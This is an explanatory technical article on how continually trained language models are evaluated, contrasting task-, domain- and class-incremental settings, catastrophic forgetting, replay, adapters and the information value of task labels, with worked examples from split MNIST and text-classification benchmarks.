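# Task-Incremental and Domain-Incremental Evaluation of Continually Trained Language Models

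## What are continual training and task identity?

Continual training is the practice of updating a language model in successive stages, each with its own data, instead of training it once on everything. The wider field is called continual learning, which van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024), in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, define as learning incrementally from a stream of data whose distribution changes over time. "Incrementally" means that new training should add to what the model could already do without overwriting it. Researchers check this by testing the model after each stage on the tasks from earlier stages, commonly in one of three settings. A task-incremental test gives the model a label identifying each item's task. A domain-incremental test gives no such label, and the model does not need to identify the task because the kind of problem stays the same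 while the inputs change. A class-incremental test also gives no label, but the model must in effect identify the task because it has to choose among the classes of all the tasks at once.

Suppose a company trains an assistant in three stages, first on customer-support questions, then on summarising documents, and finally on medical questions. After the third stage, the company wants to know whether the assistant can still help a customer whose refund is late. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) describes a similar production pipeline, whose developers first trained a model on code, mathematics and instruction-following, then extended the training to e-commerce, tool use and general question answering.

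### Why developers train in stages

When a fourth dataset arrived, it would be simpler for the company to pool it with the other three and train a new assistant from scratch. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives three objections to this approach: facts and usage keep changing, so no dataset is ever complete; privacy rules make some data unavailable; and repeating a large model's initial training costs too much to do for every update.

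According to van de Ven and colleagues, firms that use neural networks tend to retrain them periodically on all their data despite the expense, because training on the new data alone does not work and even continued training on old and new data together often gives disappointing results. Developers of large language models nevertheless routinely train in stages. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents a base model trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (word fragments) of general text, then 100 billion tokens of more specialised data, then 50 or 100 billion tokens of long documents. The later stages appeal mainly because they are so much smaller than the first. Training can also continue from one release to the next. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-V3.2*, started from a checkpoint of the company's previous model and trained it on roughly 946 billion further tokens. The data distribution stayed the same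 and the attention mechanism changed, so continued training does not always mean a new task.

### Why later training can damage earlier behaviour

A network's behaviour depends on its parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts, and different tasks share those weights. During stage 3, training adjusts the weights to reduce errors on medical questions. Because nothing in that objective refers to refunds, the weights tend to drift away from the values that suited support questions, and performance on those questions falls. Researchers call a rapid and drastic loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting.

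As van de Ven and colleagues recount, McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and Ratcliff in 1990 showed that simple networks forgot drastically after even a little training on new data. In 1986, Hinton and colleagues had guessed that forgetting might be mild, since the effects of many small updates on older tasks could mostly cancel out. Lack of capacity does not explain the forgetting, because the same network can learn the old and new tasks when their training data are interleaved.

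How badly current language models forget is less settled. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after further training, in almost 30 combinations, on 12 public benchmarks. They counted the individual answers that went from right to wrong, correcting for lucky guesses. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, with heavier losses on questions about culture and factual knowledge. This was far less than the continual-learning literature had led them to expect, and they attributed the difference to a gap between research set-ups and how developers actually train models. The assistant in the running example, trained on three narrow datasets in a row, is probably closer to the research set-ups.

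A model can also answer wrongly after training without having lost the skill. Harmon and colleagues found that a model specialised for code could answer a question about a US president and then run on into program code, which made the answer hard for the scorer to extract. A few worked examples in the prompt reduced the problem. They also cite a 2024 study by Kotha and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning skews the model's implicit inference about which task it faces but leaves the underlying ability in place. If that is right, the assistant might respond to the refund question in the style of a medical consultation even though the refund policy could still be recovered from its weights, and a label reading "support" could bring back the right answer. Forgetting would then be hard to measure separately from task identity.

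The training method also affects forgetting, though the evidence conflicts. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example answers. Reinforcement learning has the model generate its own answers and raises the probability of those that earn a reward. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model both ways on mathematics, science questions and tool use. Both methods improved the new skill, but reinforcement learning barely changed the scores on older benchmarks, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them. Forgetting increased with the KL divergence (a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another) between the original and the updated model on the new task. They explain the difference between the methods by noting that a model that trains on its own outputs tends to stay close to the original.

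Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, applied reinforcement learning in five successive stages, from human preferences through instruction-following and mathematics to software engineering, and report that later stages rarely hurt performance on earlier benchmarks. Yet their human-preference stage lowered the score on a test of strict instruction-following, partly because the two rewards conflict. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) reports that when reinforcement learning was applied to general chat and mathematics in sequence, training on the second domain typically reduced performance on the first. Harmon and colleagues saw similar forgetting under both methods when the training data were reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning probably lowers the risk of forgetting, but developers still try to limit it. *Nemotron-Cascade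 2* (2026) describes an order of stages chosen to reduce interference, and DeepSeek-AI merged reasoning, agent and alignment training into a single stage to avoid the problem.

### Baselines and remedies

Sequential fine-tuning trains a model on each stage in turn, for example support, then summarisation, then medicine, with no protection against forgetting. It usually serves as the lower baseline. Its results can depend on the order of the stages, so *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) covers all six possible orders of three different tasks.

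Joint training mixes the data of all stages into one run. It usually serves as the upper baseline because the training objective covers every task at once. But it requires the company to hold all three datasets at the same time, which often cannot be assumed in continual training.

Replay lies between these baselines. The developer mixes some data from earlier stages into later training, so a batch in stage 3 contains medical questions and a few old support questions. Training reduces the sum of the losses (the measured errors) on both. If the old data no longer exist, the earlier model can generate substitutes. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes mixing original training data with text generated by the unmodified model.

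*In-Cell Learning* (2026) gives figures for all of these on one six-task sequence containing 3,000 facts. Recall was 61.2% after joint training, 12.6% after sequential updating, and 31.0% after replay in which half of each task's training material came from earlier tasks. After five later updates, the first task kept 84.8% of its original recall with replay and 19.3% without it. Memorised facts are especially fragile, so the gaps may not be the same size for summarising or for answering medical questions.

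Parameter regularisation needs no old data. It adds a penalty for changing weights that mattered to earlier tasks. In its common form,

total loss = loss on the current task + ½ Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where θᵢ is a weight's present value, θᵢ* its value at the end of the previous stage, and Fᵢ an estimate of its importance to earlier tasks. The difficulty lies in estimating Fᵢ, since the relation between single weights and a network's behaviour is complex.

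Adapters avoid the conflict by separating the tasks. The developer freezes the main model and trains a small set of added parameters, called an adapter, for each of support, summarisation and medicine. *Recent Advances of Foundation Language Models-based Continual Learning* (Yang, Zhou et al., 2024) cites the cost of retraining billions of weights as a reason for such methods. Stage 3 cannot overwrite the support adapter because it does not update that adapter's parameters. But the system has to use the right adapter for each question. This is trivial when the question comes with a task label. Without a label, the system needs a router, a component that chooses the adapter from the input and can choose wrongly.

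### Preference training and preference scores

Support questions may have correct answers that a program can check. Much of what people want from an assistant, such as a clear tone or a useful amount of detail, has none, and developers train for it with human comparisons. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers then train a reward model, a second model that assigns each response a number r, so that preferred responses receive higher numbers. Wang and colleagues used 82,000 such pairs, part of them synthetic, and the standard Bradley–Terry formula, which turns two rewards into a probability:

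P(response A preferred to response B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

With rewards of 2 and 1, the formula gives a predicted 73% chance that a person prefers response A. Reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to produce responses with high rewards. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the assistant directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model, by raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

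A raw reward has no fixed scale. Passing it through the same function gives a preference score between 0 and 1, which in effect compares the response with an imaginary one whose reward is zero. The score predicts human preference, so a mean of 0.8 does not mean that the assistant answered 80% of the questions correctly. The prediction is less accurate on material unlike the reward model's training data. Partly for this reason, Wang and colleagues removed mathematics from their preference stage after seeing a 2% drop on a mathematics benchmark when they included it. A reward model built from support conversations could similarly misjudge medical answers.

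### Task identity and its four meanings

Task identity is a label, separate from the input text, that says which task or stage an item belongs to. In the running example, the possible labels are "support", "summarisation" and "medical". The experimenter chooses the boundaries between labels, and could instead split "medical" into symptoms and medicines. That choice can change the results. In *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning*, Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to imitate a gradually changing function. They divided the same sequence of changes into more or fewer tasks, keeping the computing budget fixed. With finer divisions, the network forgot less of the stretches that were similar to the final task and more of those that were dissimilar. This toy experiment involved no language model, but it shows that measured forgetting can depend on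 the labelling as well as on the data.

People conflate several things when they discuss whether a model "knows the task". Van de Ven and colleagues point out that "task agnostic" can mean that task identity is missing in training, that it is missing in testing, that nothing signals a switch of task, or that there are no separate tasks. Whether each of these is true of a language model is a separate question.

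A training procedure may have access to task identifiers. The company's engineers know when stage 2 begins, and their code can use that fact to create a new adapter or to store some support questions for replay. Identifiers available during training may still be unavailable during testing. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) describes a method that requires task identifiers during training but can work without them afterwards. Some researchers remove them from training as well. In *Unifying Detection and Adaptation in Task-Free Continual Learning* (2026), the data arrive as a stream of batches with neither identifiers nor marked boundaries.

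A test item may come with a label that identifies its task. If the refund question is tagged "support", the system can load the support adapter before processing the question. In a classification test, the label can also shorten the list of possible answers. For example, a network trained on animals and later on vehicles chooses only among animals when the label identifies the animal task. Both effects raise scores without changing what the model retained from training.

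A model may be able to identify the task from the prompt even when the evaluator withholds the task label. For example, "Summarise this report in two sentences" states the task, so a separate label adds little. Other prompts are ambiguous. If a customer writes "I feel dizzy since I started the tablets you sent me", the reply may need to draw on the medical training stage, the support stage or both.

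Some tests require the system to identify the task. Sorting inputs into "support", "summarisation" and "medical" is a separate problem with its own error rate. *iGSP* (2026) describes one solution for models that combine images and text. The system stores a numerical summary of each task's examples, matches a new input to the nearest summary, and falls back on the original model when no summary is close enough. Van de Ven and colleagues note that identifying the task is often particularly difficult because the system must tell apart categories it never met together in training. Identification is not always necessary, since a single model without adapters can answer the refund question without sorting it first. A system that sorts the question correctly can still give a bad answer if later training has damaged the relevant weights.

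Anyone using a published score needs to know whether the test supplied the task label. If the company's assistant answers 80% of questions correctly with the right adapter and 30% with a wrong one, a test that supplies the label reports 80%. Without the label, the router has to choose the adapter. If it chooses correctly nine times in ten, customers get correct answers 75% of the time (0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30%); if it chooses correctly only six times in ten, they get them 60% of the time. *Continual Video-MLLM Adaptation over Evolving Domains* (2026) compares performance with and without the true task label for two methods on models that process video and text. Both methods did worse without the label, and one lost much more than the other. A score obtained with the label may therefore not hold without it, and the size of the loss can't be determined from that score alone.

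## What separates the two settings?

In the late 2010s, continual-learning papers on much smaller networks reported contradictory results for the same methods. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a form of parameter regularisation, performed well in some papers and failed dramatically in others. In *Three scenarios for continual learning*, Van de Ven and Tolias (2019) found that results depended heavily on whether the tester tells the network which task an item comes from and, if not, whether the network has to work it out. Two papers can therefore use the same sequence of training tasks and still report scores that are not comparable. Van de Ven and Tolias had first proposed this three-way division of test settings in *Generative replay with feedback connections as a general strategy for continual learning* (2018), and several other groups soon adopted it.

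### Three mappings

In *Three types of incremental learning*, Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022) restated the scheme as three functions that a network may have to learn. The input is x, the "context" (their word for what most papers call the task) is c, and the answer within that context is y.

- Task-incremental: (x, c) → y
- Domain-incremental: x → y
- Class-incremental: x → (c, y)

The context is part of the input in the task-incremental setting and part of the required output in the class-incremental setting. In the domain-incremental setting, it is neither part of the input nor part of the required output.

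The supplement to *Three types of incremental learning* gives the example of a network that trains first on pictures of cats and chickens, then on pictures of dogs and ducks. In a task-incremental test, the tester names the pair, so the network only has to tell cats from chickens, or dogs from ducks. In a domain-incremental test, the question is "Is it a mammal or a bird?", which applies to pictures from either pair. In a class-incremental test, the question is "Is it a cat, a chicken, a dog or a duck?" The network does not have to identify the pair separately in this test, because the answer "dog" already places the picture in the second pair.

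These definitions cover only test time. They do not specify whether the training procedure has access to context labels, and this omission later caused trouble. The 2022 version also loosened the task-incremental setting slightly, requiring only that the tasks be clearly distinguishable, with or without an explicit label. This matters for language models whose prompts state the task.

### The same digits, three questions

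The standard demonstration is split MNIST, which divides the MNIST collection of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each (0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on). Van de Ven and Tolias trained a small network on the five pairs in order and measured its average accuracy over all of them, repeating each experiment 20 times. The table gives their results, with random guessing added for comparison. Deep generative replay is a replay method that trains a second network to produce imitation images of earlier digits.

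| | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question at test time | Pair known: is it a 0 or a 1? | Pair unknown: is it even or odd? | Pair unknown: which of the ten digits is it? |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Sequential training | 87.19% | 59.21% | 19.90% |
| EWC | 98.64% | 63.95% | 20.01% |
| Deep generative replay | 99.50% | 95.72% | 90.79% |
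| Joint training | 99.66% | 98.42% | 97.94% |

Total forgetting is a better baseline than random guessing for the sequential scores, because the network has just finished training on the last pair and should get nearly all of it right. If it has completely forgotten the other four pairs, then in the domain-incremental setting it guesses between two answers on those pairs and averages (100 + 4 × 50) / 5 = 60%. In the class-incremental setting it calls every image an 8 or a 9, gets nothing right on the earlier pairs, and averages 100 / 5 = 20%. The measured scores of 59.21% and 19.90% are almost exactly what total forgetting would produce, even though 19.90% is about twice the chance level.

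The network did much better with the label. Its average of 87.19% implies roughly 84% on the four earlier pairs, so it could still tell most 0s from 1s when those were the only two choices.

With the task label, EWC comes within about one point of joint training. Without it, EWC gains less than five points over sequential training in the domain-incremental setting and essentially nothing in the class-incremental setting. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias suggest that regularisation fails in the class-incremental setting because a network that preserves the distinction between 0 and 1 while learning the distinction between 2 and 3 is never trained to tell a 1 from a 2. Replay can provide that training because images from both pairs appear together.

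Even the 98.64% depends on how EWC's penalty strength was chosen. Several earlier reports had found EWC weak on this task-incremental test. Van de Ven and Tolias got a better score by searching a much wider range of penalty strengths and settling on values several orders of magnitude above the usual ones. Such a search normally uses data from all the tasks, which a model learning them one at a time would not have. The searches in the 2022 paper, which used the test sets, have the same limitation, as acknowledged in its supplement.

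### What the gap between the columns contains

The 87% and 59% results come from separately trained networks with different output layers, and part of the gap between them arises in training. The drop therefore doesn't measure only the effect of hiding the label from one trained network.

In the task-incremental experiments, the network had a separate pair of output units (a "head") for each task, and only the head for the task in question was active. In the domain-incremental experiments, all five tasks shared a single head with two units, so training on 8s and 9s altered the same units that had classified 0s and 1s. The class-incremental network also had a single head, with one unit per digit.

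The network turns the raw output z of each unit into a probability by comparing it with the other active units:

P(answer o) = e^(z_o) / Σ e^(z_j), summed over the active units j

For example, a network shown an image of a 0 might produce raw outputs of 2, 0, 5 and 4 for the digits 0, 1, 8 and 9, because recent training has inflated the last two. If all four units are active (and the other six contribute almost nothing), the network gives "0" a probability of about 3.5% and answers "8". If the task label switches off every unit except those for 0 and 1, the probability of "0" rises to 88%. The weights are identical in both cases, so the improvement comes entirely from excluding the wrong answers with the highest outputs.

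Some papers of the period used "multi-headed" and "single-headed" as names for kinds of test. Van de Ven and Tolias objected that a head is part of a network's architecture, whereas their settings describe the conditions of evaluation. A network can also use the task label outside its output layer, and sometimes it should. In permuted MNIST, each of ten tasks uses all ten digits but scrambles the pixels in its own fixed pattern. The label helps little in the output layer, because the pattern affects how the network should read the image. Sequential training scored 81.79% with the label there and 78.51% without it, a gap of about 3 points, compared with 28 in split MNIST. In the supplement's experiments, using the label to switch off a different random 60% of the hidden units for each task raised the score from about 79% to about 91%.

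How much a task label helps depends on the tasks and on how the system uses it. A language model that writes its answers as text normally has one output layer over its whole vocabulary, so in that respect it is single-headed in both settings. The closest equivalents to a task-specific head are an adapter chosen using the label or a short list of permitted answers.

Some of the gap between the two settings comes from difficulty rather than forgetting. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias also ran split CIFAR-100, which divides 100 classes of colour images into ten tasks of ten. Joint training, which has no earlier stage to forget, scored 78.78% in the task-incremental setting and 46.85% in the domain-incremental setting. The domain-incremental question was harder because each answer covered ten classes, one from every task, and the experimenters had assigned the classes at random, so the groups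 had no natural meaning comparable to "mammal". Joint training even did slightly better in the class-incremental setting (49.78%), where the network had 100 answers to choose from. A comparison between settings should include the joint-training score in each, so that readers can separate difficulty from forgetting.

One weakness of the task-incremental setting is that a high score can be easy to get. If the label is always available, a developer can train a separate network for each task and forget nothing, so beating sequential training is weak evidence that a method is good. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias trained separate networks on split CIFAR-100, dividing the usual number of parameters among ten small networks, and reached 76.83%. Only two of the eight other methods they tried in that setting did better. They argue that a task-incremental method should beat this baseline, since doing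 so requires some transfer of learning between tasks.

### One name, several definitions

Later authors have not agreed on what "domain-incremental" means. *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) keeps the 2019 sense, in which the inputs change, the classes stay the same, and the system neither needs nor has the task identity during evaluation. In *Incremental Concept Learning via Online Generative Memory Recall*, Li, Dong and Hu (2019) instead say that the tasks share one output layer and that the identity "is also required" during inference. They do not explain why, but they may have meant that somebody has to know the task to translate "first class" back into "0" or "2". This does not affect their results, because their method is for the class-incremental setting.

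Wang, Adel and colleagues (2024), in *Rehearsal-Free Modular and Compositional Continual Learning for Language Models*, call a test domain-incremental if the tasks share their class labels but differ in their inputs, whether or not the model is given the task identity. They evaluate their method, MoCL, partly on AfriSenti, a sentiment-classification benchmark in 12 African languages. They acknowledge that AfriSenti is, strictly speaking, domain-incremental, but they treat each language as if it had its own label set and report the results as "task-incremental" with the identity and "class-incremental" without it. (A footnote pairs the names the other way round, presumably by mistake.) Anyone looking for these results under "domain-incremental" would miss them.

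Lamers, Vidal and colleagues (2023), in *Clustering-Based Domain-Incremental Learning*, withhold the task identity during both training and testing. They cite the 2022 paper for this definition, although that paper does not specify whether the identity is available during training. Their method is designed for this stricter condition. Existing techniques store examples when a task ends, so they need to know when that happens, while theirs sorts incoming data into clusters and updates its memory after every batch. According to *Bio-inspired, task-free continual learning through activity regularization* (2023), the 2019 scheme assumes that the identity is available during training in all three settings. The paper states that its own experiments depart from this by removing all task information from the domain- and class-incremental settings.

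Other definitions start from the data. *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios* (2018) classifies tests by what differs between an old task and a new one. If only the input distribution differs, the test is domain-incremental. If the label distribution differs too, it is class-incremental, and if the output spaces are also separate, it is task-incremental. *Privacy-preserving continual learning methods for medical image classification* (2023) likewise identifies the domain-incremental setting by its unchanged output space. *A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) combines the two approaches. It calls a test domain-incremental when the tasks have the same label set. When the label sets do not overlap, the test is task-incremental if the task identity is available and class-incremental if it is not.

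Whether two tasks share the same labels depends on how the classes are defined. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias point out that a 0 and a 2 belong to the same class if the question is "even or odd?" but to different classes if it is "which digit?" Surveys can therefore disagree about whether the label spaces in the same setting are disjoint. Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe class-incremental tasks as having disjoint label spaces. Minhas, Putra and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning with Neuromorphic Computing*, mark the output space for these tasks as not disjoint, probably because the classes all share one output layer.

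### Two facts that a paper has to state

*An Appraisal of Incremental Learning Methods* (2020) criticises the three-way scheme for not drawing a good conceptual distinction between the settings. Separating what changes between stages from what the tester tells the model removes much of the confusion. The names in this table follow van de Ven and Tolias.

| What changes between stages | Tester supplies the task identity | Tester withholds the task identity |
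|---|---|---|
| The inputs change; the possible answers stay the same | **Task-incremental.** "The pixels have scrambling pattern 3. Which digit is it?" | **Domain-incremental.** "Which digit is it?", with the pattern unknown |
| The inputs and the possible answers both change | **Task-incremental.** "Is it a 0 or a 1?" | **Class-incremental.** "Which of the ten digits is it?" |

Papers disagree about which cells count as domain-incremental. Li and colleagues use the term for the top-left cell, while Wang, Adel and colleagues use it for the whole top row. Lamers and colleagues use it for the top-right cell with an extra restriction on training. Minhas and colleagues list this restricted version as a separate setting called "discrete task agnostic". The survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues has no obvious name for the top-left cell, since its task-incremental setting requires different label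 sets.

Results on Split MNIST show why a paper needs to state both whether the task identity was withheld and whether every task had the same possible answers. If it states only that the task identity was withheld, sequential training could have scored 59% or 20%. If it states only that every task had the same two answers, the score could have been 59% without the task identity or 87% with it. The paper should also describe the training conditions. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias recommend that domain-incremental papers state whether the training procedure had context labels or boundaries, because the term "domain-incremental" does not specify this.

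Language models are harder to place in the table than digit classifiers. Suppose a company trains its assistant to answer refund questions about clothes, then phones, then furniture. The kind of problem stays the same, so an unlabelled test is domain-incremental (the top-right cell). If the assistant instead has to forward each message to a department, and every stage adds new departments, the unlabelled test is class-incremental. The hardest case is an assistant trained on support, summarising and medical questions. Formally, its set of possible answers never changes, because it can always produce any text, so every unlabelled test of it counts as domain-incremental. But the assistant clearly has to recognise whether a user wants a summary or advice, so the formal criterion seems too weak here. A paper on such a model should describe how the tasks differ instead of relying on the setting's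 name.

A test in the top-right cell can still contain a class-incremental problem if the system uses a router to identify the context. The supplement to the 2022 paper notes that learning this mapping, x → c, as new contexts arrive is class-incremental learning. A company that gives its assistant one adapter for clothes and another for phones, with a router to choose between them, has therefore added the hardest of the three problems to a test that did not require it. This may still be worthwhile if the router is accurate.

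### Stages without clear boundaries

All of this assumes that one stage ends before the next begins. In 2019, van de Ven and Tolias wrote that their settings "no longer apply" when tasks blend into one another. The 2022 paper removed this restriction by separating the set of contexts from the stream of data. At each step t, the probability of drawing an example from context c is p(c, t). With sharp boundaries, p is 1 for the current context and 0 for the rest. With gradual change, several contexts have intermediate values at once, and an old context can return. The three mappings still apply because they concern what the network must produce from an input, regardless of the order in which the contexts arrived.

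The supplement tests this with a blurred version of split MNIST. Each pair of digits fades in over 1,000 training steps, stays for 1,000 and fades out over another 1,000, and the first pair comes back at the end. Sequential training scored 97.21% in the task-incremental setting, 74.77% in the domain-incremental and 43.06% in the class-incremental. These scores are higher than those with sharp boundaries, probably in large part because the first pair's return means the network has recently trained on more than one task. The settings rank in the same order as with sharp boundaries, and the broad pattern among methods is also the same. In the domain-incremental setting, replaying stored examples scored 95.72%, while a modified regularisation method scored 78.42%.

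Blurred task boundaries affect the training methods more. Regularisation methods usually recalculate which weights are important at the end of each task, but here no task clearly ends. The experimenters had one such method recalculate every 100 steps instead, and left out EWC because recalculating that often would have taken too much computation.

Researchers call this kind of learning task-free, but they use that term no more consistently than "domain-incremental". Lamers and colleagues and *Bio-inspired, task-free continual learning through activity regularization* use it to mean that the learner receives no task information. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also require different label sets. They describe task identity as absent at test time in their list of settings but as "optionally available" in their formal table. Minhas and colleagues reserve the term "continuous task agnostic" for streams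 with no explicit boundaries.

Real updates can also mix the settings. The supplement describes a test in which the digits arrive in pairs while the images rotate by varying amounts, and the tester can reveal or withhold the pair and the rotation independently. An assistant's data could change similarly if the company added new departments while customers began writing in new languages. Forwarding a message to the right department would then be class-incremental with respect to the departments and domain-incremental with respect to the languages, so a single label for the whole test would describe only one of the two changes.

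## Does the prompt already reveal the task?

The three settings treat a test item and its task label as separate. This works for a digit classifier, because an image of a 3 doesn't indicate whether the experimenter wants "odd" or "3". But a language model's prompt often states the task, so withholding the label may remove very little information.

The settings also fit the models' outputs badly. In *Progressive Prompts*, Razdaibiedina, Mao and colleagues (2023) ran the same tasks on two models, BERT and T5. They gave BERT, which turns a text into a numerical representation, a separate output layer for each task, like the multi-headed digit networks. T5 writes its answers as words such as "True" or "False", so it needed no added layer, and its formal set of possible outputs was the same for every task.

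The survey by Yang and colleagues shows the resulting confusion. It lists the methods LFPT5 as domain-incremental, Progressive Prompts as task-incremental and IDBR as class-incremental. Yet Razdaibiedina and colleagues compared Progressive Prompts with the other two on essentially the same text-classification datasets. The number of classes varies between 4 and 14 across these datasets, so they don't meet the survey's definition of domain-incremental learning, which requires the class labels to stay the same.

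### Two uses of a task label

A task label can give the system information about the expected answer that the input doesn't contain. It can also let the system switch to parameters that later training never changed. Published comparisons often don't separate these two benefits.

The permuted-digit experiments of van de Ven and colleagues roughly separate the benefit of knowing the task from the benefit of giving each task some separate parameters. Using the task label to switch off hidden units raised the accuracy of sequential training from about 79% to about 91%. Joint training scored 97.9% without the label, and the same when the label switched off hidden units or selected an output layer. A network trained on all tasks at once therefore gained nothing from the label, presumably because it could recognise the scrambling pattern from the image. This means the sequentially trained network's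 gain of nearly 12 points must have come almost entirely from the separate parameters. Separate parameters helped much less when replay already limited forgetting. Replaying generated images scored 95.2% with or without them, and replaying stored images gained about two points.

Progressive Prompts uses the label for separation. The main model stays frozen, and each task gets a short series of trainable vectors, called a soft prompt, which the system places in front of the input text. After training on task k, the input is

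[P_k, …, P_1, x]

where P_k is the soft prompt for task k and x is the text. The developers freeze P_k when the task ends, and at test time the label determines which soft prompts to load.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning*, avoid that choice. Their method, O-LoRA, trains a new adapter for each task and penalises any overlap between the directions in which it and the earlier adapters change the model. It then adds all the adapters to the original weights:

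W = W_init + Σ A_i B_i

where A_i and B_i are the two small matrices that make up the adapter for task i. Every test item goes through the same merged model. Training still requires the task identity, as they acknowledge, but testing doesn't require it for choosing parameters. Whether the model learns the task in some other way depends on what its prompts contain.

### What the information is worth

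The information value of the task label can be defined exactly. Let X be the prompt, Y the correct answer and T the task identity for an example drawn at random from the test data. If a predictor assigns probability q(y|x) to the correct answer y, its log loss is log₂(1/q(y|x)) bits. The loss is 0 bits when that probability is 1, and 1 bit when it is one half.

For one particular prompt x, let p(y|x) be the true probabilities of the possible answers. The predictor's expected loss is

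Σ_y p(y|x) log₂(1/q(y|x)) = H(Y|X=x) + KL(p‖q)

H is the entropy, the uncertainty that remains about the answer after someone has read the prompt. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p. The best possible predictor therefore has an expected loss equal to the entropy. Averaged over all prompts, that is H(Y|X). The same argument for a predictor that also receives the task identity gives H(Y|X,T). The difference is the conditional mutual information:

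H(Y|X) − H(Y|X,T) = I(Y;T|X)

This is the average number of bits of information that the task identity provides about the desired answer beyond what the prompt provides. It cannot be negative.

The choice of log loss here has a theoretical basis. In *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information*, Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014) considered every measure that defines the value of extra information as the drop in the best achievable loss. Their only condition was that recoding the target, while keeping everything in it that relates to the extra information, must not increase that information's measured value. If the target has at least three possible values, only conditional mutual information satisfies this condition, up to a constant factor, but with two possible values other measures do too.

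Suppose that "Summarise this thread" should produce one line in task A and a list in task B, that the two tasks are equally common, and that Y records only the format. Without the task identity, the best predictor gives each format a probability of one half and has a loss of 1 bit. With the identity, its loss is zero, so the identity provides 1 bit of information about Y. If the prompt instead reads "Summarise this thread in one line", and both tasks require one line for that prompt, the loss is zero with or without the identity. The prompt can also contain partial clues to the task. If the thread's contents always make one of the tasks 90% likely, the identity provides about 0.47 bits.

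Knowing the task identity adds at most H(T|X) of information about the correct answer, where H(T|X) is the uncertainty about the task that remains once the prompt is known. But it may add none, even when the task is impossible to guess from the prompt. For example, if two tasks ask for a star rating of the same kind of review on the same scale, a predictor doesn't need to know which dataset the review came from.

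The argument so far assumes an ideal predictor. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an encrypted message, which has high mutual information with an opponent's plans even though an interceptor with limited computing power can't read it. The paper proposes measuring only the information that a restricted family of predictors can use, and *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version of that measure. A label that repeats what the prompt already implies gives an ideal predictor no new information, but it might still help a small model, because a plain label is easier to use than clues scattered through a long thread.

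I(Y;T|X) also says nothing about forgetting. It depends only on the test data and stays the same if the model forgets everything. For a real model, the measured difference in log loss between testing without the label and testing with it is

measured gap = I(Y;T|X) + (excess loss without the label − excess loss with it)

where "excess" means the loss above the best achievable in that condition. The effects of forgetting and of separate parameters appear in the excess terms. If forgetting raises both terms equally, the measured gap doesn't change at all.

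In *Learn or Recall?*, Zheng, Qiu and Ma (2023) provide a case where nearly all the damage is excess loss. They trained a 410-million-parameter model in 15 stages to classify users' requests by intent. After sequential fine-tuning, the model's own classifier averaged 9.3% accuracy without a task label. They then froze the model and trained a new classifier on top of it with data from all 15 tasks, which reached 91.1%, again without a task label at test time. The text of a request is therefore usually enough to identify its intent. The original classifier scored low because later stages had pushed it out of place, and repairing it would not have required adding information to the prompts.

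### What benchmark prompts contain

Razdaibiedina and colleagues assembled a sequence of 15 text-classification datasets that has become a common test. It combines news, reviews and encyclopedia entries with tasks from GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language-understanding tests. They assume the model has the task identity during both training and testing. Wang, Chen and colleagues reuse the sequence for what they call a more challenging setting, in which the model predicts a label "without knowing which task it belongs to". But each of their prompts contains an instruction and a list of permitted answers as well as the text. The table gives shortened versions of the instructions for every dataset except COPA, a test of causal reasoning.

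| Instruction | Datasets | Number of classes |
|---|---|---|
| What is the logical relationship between the sentences? | MNLI, CB, RTE | 3, 3, 2 |
| What is the sentiment of the paragraph? | Amazon, Yelp, SST-2, IMDB | 5, 5, 2, 2 |
| What is the topic of the paragraph? | AG News, Yahoo, DBpedia | 4, 10, 14 |
| Do the sentences have the same meaning? | QQP | 2 |
| Is the question true or false, given the passage? | BoolQ | 2 |
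| Is the candidate answer true or false, given the passage and question? | MultiRC | 2 |
| Does the word have the same sense in both sentences? | WiC | 2 |

If each of these 14 datasets supplies the same number of test items, the dataset's identity contains log₂ 14 ≈ 3.8 bits. The instruction reduces this to about 1.25 bits, so it alone reveals two-thirds of the supposedly withheld identity. If the permitted answers are each dataset's own classes, they reveal more. Before looking at the text, a reader could then confuse only Amazon with Yelp, SST-2 with IMDB, and MNLI with CB, which leaves at most 0.43 bits. The two datasets in each pair also require the same kind of answer, so knowing which one an item came from would barely help predict Y.

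The setting of Wang, Chen and colleagues therefore does restrict the parameters, since the system cannot load a task's own adapter, but it barely restricts the information available to the system. Their comparison with label-using methods doesn't measure the value of the label either. They report averages of 69.6% for O-LoRA and 77.9% for Progressive Prompts on the long sequence. The three scores behind the Progressive Prompts average are identical to those Razdaibiedina and colleagues had reported for BERT on a sequence of five datasets, whereas they had reported 79.5% for T5 on all 15. The three scores seem to have come from the wrong experiment, and nothing suggests that the original runs used the O-LoRA instructions.

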